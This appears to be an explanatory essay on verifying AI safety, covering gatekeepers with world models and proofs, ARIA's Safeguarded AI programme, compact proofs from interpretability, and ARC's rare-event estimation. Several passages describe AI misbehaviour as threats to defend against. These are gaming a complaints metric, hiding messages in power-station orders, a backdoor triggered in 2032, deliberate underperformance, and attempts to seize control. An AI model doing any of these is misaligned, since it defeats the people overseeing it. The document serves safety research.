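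The most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an accident of this kind. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and the software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when it received that signal. The sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements didn't describe it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 m above the ground. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software followed its written requirements.

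A supporter of contracts can reply that a contract was missing. If the engineers had written down that the software assumes a signal means contact, and that the sensors don't guarantee this, they would have found the mismatch on paper. Agarwal and colleagues report that contracts between hardware designers aren't always explicit, and that trying to prove things about an interface can help designers write those contracts down. Ladkin, in a report on classifying the components of complex systems, points out that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how people divide the system. If the sensors and the landing software count as one component, this was a component failure.

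The reply works for the lander because the missing fact was known, but it is less convincing when nobody knows what to write in the contract. Dulac and colleagues note that foam had been coming off the Space Shuttle's external tank for two decades and engineers still didn't fully understand why. The engineers could have written a contract limiting the size of the pieces, but they had no way to show that the tank met it.

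Leveson's view leaves room for safe complex systems. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers can often redesign a system so that its parts interact less. They therefore consider the sociologist Charles Perrow too pessimistic in arguing that accidents are inevitable where parts interact in unexpected ways and a disturbance in one quickly affects the others. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, strictly controls how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This supports the reply to Wentworth about interfaces, but air traffic control had changed little in 30 years, so its operators had had time to learn how it could go wrong.

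For AI, the system may also include the people who use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property of the whole system of technology, people and organisations, and that the system's boundary is often hard to define. This makes contracts harder to write, because someone first has to decide what counts as a component and what as its surroundings. A hospital could prove that a diagnostic program always flags uncertain cases, but patients' safety would still depend on whether busy doctors read the flags.

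## Can a general-purpose AI be placed inside a verified system?

The neural networks in the verified systems described so far are small and have one narrow job, such as steering a simulated racing car. A large language model is far too big for current verifiers, and nobody can write a contract that covers everything people ask of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach that can leave such a model unexplained and verify what it does instead. It needs three components:

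- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI or its output meets the specification if the world model is right.

A gatekeeper, a trusted component between the AI and the world, then lets an action through only if it comes with such a guarantee. Like the pump's cut-off, it takes no account of how the AI works. But the cut-off only reacted to a gauge, while a gatekeeper checks an action's consequences before it happens.

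### One order to a power station

Suppose an AI plans a city's electricity supply half an hour at a time. A power station in the city can produce up to 1,500 MW, and a single line brings in the rest from outside, where there is plenty of capacity. The specification is that the line never carries more than 1,000 MW and the city never runs short. The world model predicts that, over the next half hour, demand will be between 1,900 and 2,100 MW and the station's output will stay within 20 MW of the level ordered.

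The AI first proposes 1,000 MW. The station might then produce only 980 MW while demand is at its highest, so the line would have to carry

2,100 − 980 = 1,120 MW

The gatekeeper blocks this order. The AI then proposes 1,150 MW and attaches a calculation of the most the line could have to carry:

2,100 − 1,130 = 970 MW

The gatekeeper repeats the subtraction and sends the order to the station. It would accept any order from 1,120 to 1,500 MW, whatever the AI's reasons for choosing it. A real grid has many lines and would need much longer proofs, but checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

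Demand may still leave the predicted range. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can bring everything to a safe state. If demand passes 2,100 MW, the proof no longer applies, but the line stays within its limit until demand reaches 2,130 MW. The backup must raise the station's output before then, because switching off the AI alone would leave the output at 1,150 MW.

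### How strict is each component?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
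| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against ones people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures from the outside |
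| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
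| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider verifier levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on a proof checker of a few hundred lines instead of reading the proof. The power-station order has a level 10 proof and a level 3 specification. Its world model is at about level 3 if grid engineers have audited the ranges.

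A high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. For example, the proofs about aircraft taxiing with generated runway images were at level 9, but the image generator is a black-box simulator, which is level 1.

Proofs at the top levels currently take a lot of specialist work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do much of it. To limit the risk, these systems would be given only material from mathematics and computer science and would interact only with a proof checker.

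### Where interpretability comes in

The AI behind the gatekeeper can remain a black box, but the world model should ideally be interpretable, because people have to judge whether it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues mention other uses for interpretability. Researchers might divide a single model into parts and estimate each part's failure rate separately, as engineers do with redundant sensors. Researchers might also convert what a network has learned into code that a program can verify.

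A more direct alternative would be to extract an understandable policy (the rule by which an AI chooses its actions) and prove it safe without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this will often be harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. The researchers treat which approach is harder as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

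The specification can also reintroduce opaque networks. At level 4, it might use a neural network to define what counts as a person. A proof that the system never hits a person would then depend on that network, so someone would have to explain or test the network.

### Can the world model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that we have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. He thought that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about starting conditions to support strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

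Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to such objections that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. "Demand will be between 1,900 and 2,100 MW" can be true even if nobody knows exactly what demand will be. This kind of description is a sound overapproximation, which means it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would list the ways a person might behave without predicting which one will occur, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them.

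However, bounds that are too cautious can make the gatekeeper block every order. If the operator can be sure only that demand will stay between 1,500 and 2,700 MW, the order has to be at least 1,720 MW, which is more than the station can produce. One critic, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, dismissed the idea that useful sound overapproximations are feasible.

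One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. Its developers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But a gatekeeper needs a proven limit on the model's error, and nobody had proved one. Her other example is a guarantee that a virus can't infect people. She argues that this would require checking whether any of its proteins can get it into human cells, not simulating a whole body. She acknowledges that the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

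Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that world models learned from data are good at prediction but also usually lack explicit assumptions, limits on their uncertainty and information about what causes what. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An engineer needs to know how a particular car's safety changes as visibility gets worse, and the correlation alone doesn't show this.

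Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate enough world models must be possible. But a verifier has to rule out every plan that would cause a blackout, while an AI needs only one that works. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI's own network, where nobody can audit it.

### What is a proof about a model worth?

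However good the model, the proof is about the model and not about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for the difference. If an AI provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the AI meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model of the city's supply is wrong in one half hour out of 1,000. The guarantee is then 99.9% for a single half hour, about 95% for a day and about 71% for a week.

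Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof then covers a shorter period, but a grid that runs all week still goes through 336 half hours. The weekly figure improves only if someone corrects the model in the meantime or the monitor catches its errors in time. No proof can supply ε, which has to come from past data or expert judgement, so the final guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

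A capable AI can also make errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose power from the city's station is expensive. An AI looking for the cheapest acceptable order would choose exactly 1,120 MW, leaving no slack. If demand then reached 2,101 MW, the line could overload. A less thorough planner would usually leave some slack by accident.

Supporters reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and other outsiders can then challenge them, which is much harder when they are hidden in training data. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, added that formal proofs don't make safety easy, but a complex system without them is probably unsafe because powerful AIs are likely to find and exploit every weakness. This is a good argument for using proofs where possible, but it doesn't show that people can model the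 rest of the world well enough.

The critic from the workshop liked the idea of a monitor but thought it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The dispute is partly about words, because the proof guarantees a result if certain assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. One researcher who works on the approach treats the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and conceded that this makes "guaranteed safe" a misnomer.

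### Harm, persuasion and hidden messages

It is easy to specify that a line must not carry more than 1,000 MW, but much harder to specify that an AI must not harm anyone. People disagree about what counts as harm, and simple substitutes tend to fail once an AI optimises for them. If an operator measures harm by the number of complaints, for example, an AI could meet the target by making it harder to complain. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but enforcing that would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which the decomposition route would have to provide.

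Supporters mostly reply that the specification can be narrower. A gatekeeper for a power grid needs a list of states to avoid rather than a theory of human values. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that it can be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a safe distance from other objects even if they can't define mathematically what its camera should recognise as a pedestrian.

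This reply doesn't help much with human psychology. Ammann sees the approach as a way to use AIs that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit people. Another critic, who had studied program synthesis, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If this model of psychology allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, no message will pass verification. If it excludes certain reactions, someone has to show that no message could cause them, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

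Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The AI would have to give answers with precise specifications, such as orders to a power station. But even a number can carry a hidden message. There are 381 acceptable whole-number orders between 1,120 and 1,500 MW, so each order could carry

log₂ 381 ≈ 8.6 bits

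Over the 48 orders in a day, this comes to about 410 bits, enough for a text of about 50 letters. Another AI with access to the grid's data could read it.

Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the specification requires the cheapest safe order and only one order qualifies, the AI can either give that order or refuse, so its response conveys at most one bit. For tasks where this is too strict, she suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can convey.

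### How much work could pass through a gatekeeper?

The critic with a background in program synthesis also asked what share of economically valuable work has answers that someone can prove correct and unique. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggest that this depends heavily on the field. For translating a program into another language, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. For a medical AI, the specification is that the system diagnoses diseases precisely and recommends effective treatment, which describes the goal but is far from a statement that a verifier could check.

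Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a mix of methods but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The workshop critic's related complaint was that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when discussing whether the approach can work, but about the need for guarantees for AI in general when explaining why it matters.

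Ammann agrees that each application may be narrow but argues that many of them together could cover a lot. She mentions power grids, supply chains and research processes. She expects the greatest early benefit from securing critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage that hostile people or AIs can do. Certificates could also let parties that don't trust each other check whether the other side has kept an agreement.

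Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA. A biological safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would let the machine make only those. That specification is much easier to verify than one for determining which sequences are safe, but researchers would have to wait for the board to approve anything new.

These replies make a good case for gatekeepers at particularly dangerous points, but they don't show how to put everything a general-purpose AI does behind one. If the AI that plans the city's power supply also gives people health advice, that advice still comes without a guarantee.

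### What happened when ARIA funded the idea

The critic from the workshop also called the proposal vaporware. A supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. Some of the money comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59m programme. Dalrymple directed it until he became its technical advisor and Ammann took over.

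In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann describes the original plan from early 2024. The programme would first show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It would then use this success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The plan included a machine-learning project, practical applications, and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA offered £18m to a single new organisation for the machine-learning project. ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025) explains that the winner would explore how a securely contained AI could train control systems that people can verify against mathematical models.

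ARIA cancelled this grant in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would therefore probably arrive without a dedicated team. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications that would have used AI in physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, a hypothesis it now considers falsified. In her thesis, Ammann moved the £18m to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She also thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

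ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not because a gatekeeper had failed a test. It cancelled the grant before any team had received the money to develop the machine learning for the full workflow, so neither the cancellation nor the new focus is evidence of whether the approach can work. The change postpones a test of the hardest question, whether people can model a complicated physical system well enough. Ammann still lists electricity dispatch as a possible later application.

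Software is an easier place to start because its surroundings are simpler: a remote attacker can only send data to a program. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure now connected over the internet.

In May 2026, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20m for three to six "blue teams" and one "red team". The blue teams would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and the red team would try to break it. Each eight-week cycle would consist of six weeks of building and proving, one of attack and one of review.

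ARIA wanted a red team because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions about attackers may leave out real methods of attack. These are the same gaps as in the power-grid example, on a smaller scale. In the call, ARIA also says it does not expect proofs to stop phishing, attacks on badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

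The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together should produce a single definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A team working on medicine supplies has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun working with companies on applications.

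ARIA has not yet reported a general-purpose AI working behind a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. It planned to start the first cybersecurity projects on 1 September 2026. On the funding page of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA still said it would name the successful teams in the coming months, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October as the next deadline for blue teams.

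## Can understanding a model's parts yield a proof about its behaviour?

A gatekeeper needs no explanation of the AI behind it, but some researchers use an explanation of a network to prove something about its behaviour. Knowing how the network works should let them skip most of the cases that a proof would otherwise have to cover.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of very small transformers' parts to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. By contrast, verifiers that use bound propagation mostly prove that a network's answer stays the same near one particular input, and make little use of what the network has learned.

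### A model that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences.

Information can take three paths through such a model. The attention path determines how much weight the head gives to each of the four numbers. The copying path determines what the head passes on from the numbers it attends to. The direct path carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

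The researchers worked out what these paths do in one model and then confirmed that the other 150 work in much the same way. The models find the largest number by attending to it most and copying it. The weight the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. If the other three numbers are each 1 below the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention, and if they are 5 below, it gets more than 99%. The copying path then raises the score of whichever number the head attends to. This path is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

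### How each insight shortens the proof

Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design, so running the calculation on a particular model's weights gives a proven lower bound on that model's accuracy. Because the argument is short compared with the calculation, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

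The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The next proof uses the split into paths. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of two distracting numbers can't hurt the result more than the worse of them alone. To show that the model handles 7, 50, 31, 20 correctly, the proof only has to check simpler sequences such as 7, 50, 7, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the calculation can store each path's contributions and reuse them. This cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It certifies only 95% accuracy because it assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts a sequence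 as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails.

A sub-cubic proof can't examine every combination of largest, last and third number, so the researchers used what they knew about attention. Numbers far below the largest get very little weight, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the head copies whichever of them would hurt the model's answer most. It also assumes the worst case for the direct path, without checking whether the two worst cases can occur on the same sequence.

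| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70% |
| The same without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 35% |

The "mean+diff" trick reduces the cost of combining separate worst cases. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where both terms depend on the same number y, and g also depends slightly on another number z:

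- When y is low, f is at least 0 and g lies between 10 and 11.
- When y is high, f is at least 10 and g lies between 0 and 1.

The sum is never below 10. But a proof that minimises each term separately combines f = 0 from the first case with g = 0 from the second, so its bound is 0. The interval calculation for the pump's controller was too loose for the same reason.

With the trick, the proof first adds the average of g for each y to f. This gives at least 0 + 10.5 in the first case and 10 + 0.5 in the second, so 10.5 in both. As g is never more than 0.5 below its average, the sum is at least

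10.5 − 0.5 = 10

The trick helps only where a term depends heavily on one number and barely on the other. The researchers knew where to apply it because they had already worked out what each path responds to.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out with zeros or average values. When Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero, the models' average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that the part is unimportant, but it doesn't give a low-compute proof about every sequence.

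A proof in effect performs a pessimal ablation, which sets everything unexplained to the values that would most reduce the model's performance. If the explained parts put the correct answer 10 points ahead of the next-best answer, and the unexplained parts can change this lead by at most 4 points, the model's answer is guaranteed to be correct. If the lead is only 3 points, the proof has to count the model's answer as wrong, even if the unexplained parts increase the lead.

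Such assumptions can greatly reduce the accuracy a proof certifies. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The direct path hardly matters in practice, but the proof had to establish that with little computation. When the researchers approximated the path and used a standard bound on the approximation error, the certified accuracy fell to 0.0003%. A sharper bound on the same error raised it to 63%.

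The bounds can also indicate how faithful an explanation is. Some proofs replace the attention path with a simple rule that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, certified accuracy tended to be higher for models that followed this rule more closely. In one group of proofs, how closely the models followed the rule accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

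In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because the proofs account for both accuracy and simplicity. A vague explanation leads to a loose bound, and one that only lists what the model does leads to a long proof.

### Why small leftovers become a large error

The attention path is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole product with a simple approximation and lose little accuracy. When they instead approximated the matrices separately, each approximation was still good, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound vacuous.

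They call this problem compounding structureless error. Suppose a model has 20 components, and each adds an unexplained error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about

0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45

The proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives

0.1 × 20 = 2

If the correct answer leads by 1, the model will usually be right, but this method can't prove it. A stronger proof would need a reason why the errors can't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short, understandable reason. The errors don't line up because nothing causes them to, and that is hard to turn into a proof.

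The study has other limits. The researchers found no way to bound the copying path with little computation, so even their shortest proofs multiply out its matrices in full. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. The pessimal assumptions are meant to make a proof cover every input, but the property certified here is average accuracy, which allows some wrong answers. A safety requirement such as "never exceed 10 bar" would need a bound with no exceptions.

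### How far the method has reached

Later studies applied compact proofs to other mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that combine operations, such as two ways of shuffling a pack of cards. Two earlier studies of this task had given explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as inconsistent with each other. The new explanation included structure that both had missed, and the proofs supported it for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models for which the proofs failed turned out to work differently. A failed proof can therefore reveal a wrong explanation, though the bound may also just be too loose.

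Modular addition is the kind used on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers had explained most of a transformer that does this, but one account treated its MLP as a black box, and another described an MLP by listing its output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a shorter description of the MLP, as a form of numerical integration. The neurons' contributions add up roughly as thin slices add up to the area under a curve. This description matters because ordinary language models have an MLP in every layer, and the models that find the largest number have none.

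In all these studies, people had to write a new proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to avoid this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activity in several layers. Once there is a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it should work for any model that has one. The proof follows the error through the model:

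error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.3, 0.7 and then 1.5 after the fourth, so the errors compound as before.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The neuron applies ReLU to their sum, so a proof can't calculate each feature's effect separately and add up the results. To keep the proof short, the researchers treat all but the strongest feature at each neuron as error. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total on average. Penalising these overlaps during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and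 to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher.

This was enough for non-vacuous bounds on single MLP layers, but not on the whole model. The crosscoder's reconstruction also got worse deeper in the model, recovering more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions but only 13% of the last one's. Compact proofs of whole-model accuracy therefore still work only for toy tasks. Provable circuit discovery, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims only to prove that a circuit agrees with the model over a region of inputs.

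### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones may be one way to avoid compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped fund their work, now pursues this idea. It tries to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure, and no longer tries to prove a limit on that behaviour.

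ARC is mainly concerned with events too rare for testing to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests in 2026 might never trigger the bad behaviour, but it would become common later.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone who understands the network can see that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

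10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

She would need about three million samples to estimate the three separate probabilities, but about 10¹⁸ to see the catastrophe itself.

Her estimate in the same example is unproven because it assumes that the three conditions are independent. If she knows only their separate probabilities, she can prove only that the catastrophe has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶, since all three conditions might always occur together. The estimate is a trillion times lower than that, and it would be far too low if one unusual input could trigger all three.

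### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave its research a definite target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that for every network architecture there is an estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that for any chosen tolerance ε:

- The algorithm takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
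- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

For ε = 0.01, the algorithm is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and it must be about as accurate as the average of 10,000 random outputs. The explanation counts as short if its length is at most proportional to the number of weights.

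Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called a context, and judges the algorithm by its average error over randomly chosen contexts. There are normally too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but illustrates it with a network that takes 20-bit strings as input, which gives about a million possible inputs. Suppose an explanation of the network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate about 0.0001, because nothing known about the network's structure implies that the other inputs behave like these 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this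 exists, and the mechanistic method needs that explanation to get the right answer.

Some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. For example, the output might depend on only 10 bits and be effectively random for each of their 1,024 combinations. In ARC's view, the explanation should then identify the 10 bits and the algorithm should check the combinations, which still does at least as well as sampling. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because it can't expect to do much better in such cases. It hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

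### Following averages through a network

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how values are distributed. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances (which measure how values vary together), and higher-order ones describe lopsidedness and more complicated relationships. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input.

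Take an input x that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x)

Each has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Suppose a third neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The mean of a + b is 0.80. If the algorithm ignores how a and b are related, it adds their variances and gets 0.68. But when one of them is active the other is zero, which gives them a covariance of −0.16, so the true variance is

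0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36

The algorithm then estimates the third neuron's average output by assuming that a + b follows a bell curve. The estimate is 0.24 without the covariance and 0.15 with it, compared with a true value of 0.17. The remaining error arises because a + b doesn't follow a bell curve, and higher cumulants can correct for that.

In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small, almost independent contributions. The distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants (statistics such as the mean and variance) approximate it well. A proof would have to allow for the contributions combining in the worst possible way, whereas cumulant propagation assumes that they don't unless the cumulants it tracks indicate otherwise.

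### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on MLPs with random weights. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. They proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and the speedup applies only when the required error is small enough.

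In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues measured computation in arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised them for hardware.

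The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers estimated how often an output exceeded a high threshold, using about as many operations as it takes to sample 5,695 inputs. An event that happens once in 570,000 cases will almost certainly not appear in that many samples. The algorithm estimated probabilities of this size with an error of less than 30%, and it remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

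Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They eventually hope to train models against estimates of rare disasters that never occur during training.

### What is missing for trained networks

All of this relies on the weights being random. Training creates specific relationships among many neurons, and these can matter more than the averages and covariances that the algorithm tracks. For the pump, one such relationship might be a combination of ten signals that occurs only before a burst pipe. There are too many possible combinations to track, so ARC wants to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones matter and update this advice at every step of training. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and the update to the inductive step. It has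 the base case, at least for wide networks that aren't too deep, but not the inductive step.

In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but even that problem remained unsolved. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and nobody has one for the text that language models receive.

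Researchers are still far from fully understanding even small trained networks. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

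Christiano describes the research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training the network to do it, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

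ARC is also running a contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The second uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and is open for submissions until 17 October 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). The change should favour ARC's method if, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, its error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which has fallen from 1/8 to 1/64. Even if the method clearly beat sampling, the result would apply only to random networks.

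### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimation algorithm has to use it. ARC does want the explanation to be complete, whereas most interpretability researchers want a partial account that a person can follow.

Such an explanation wouldn't be a certificate either. ARC's preferred guarantee is that explanations produced alongside training are good enough on average, and it doesn't require the algorithm to check that an explanation is accurate. An outsider relying on an estimate would have to trust the process that produced the explanation or, if the event is common enough, check the estimate against samples.

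People would learn about a model by using an algorithm to estimate probabilities. Christiano's example is a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The algorithm would never identify the lack of effort, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in those games. To detect an AI's attempt to seize control, someone could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong. The estimate should jump when the attempt begins, unless the AI could hide the evidence so well that an investigation would find nothing.

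## Can an interpretation itself be verified?

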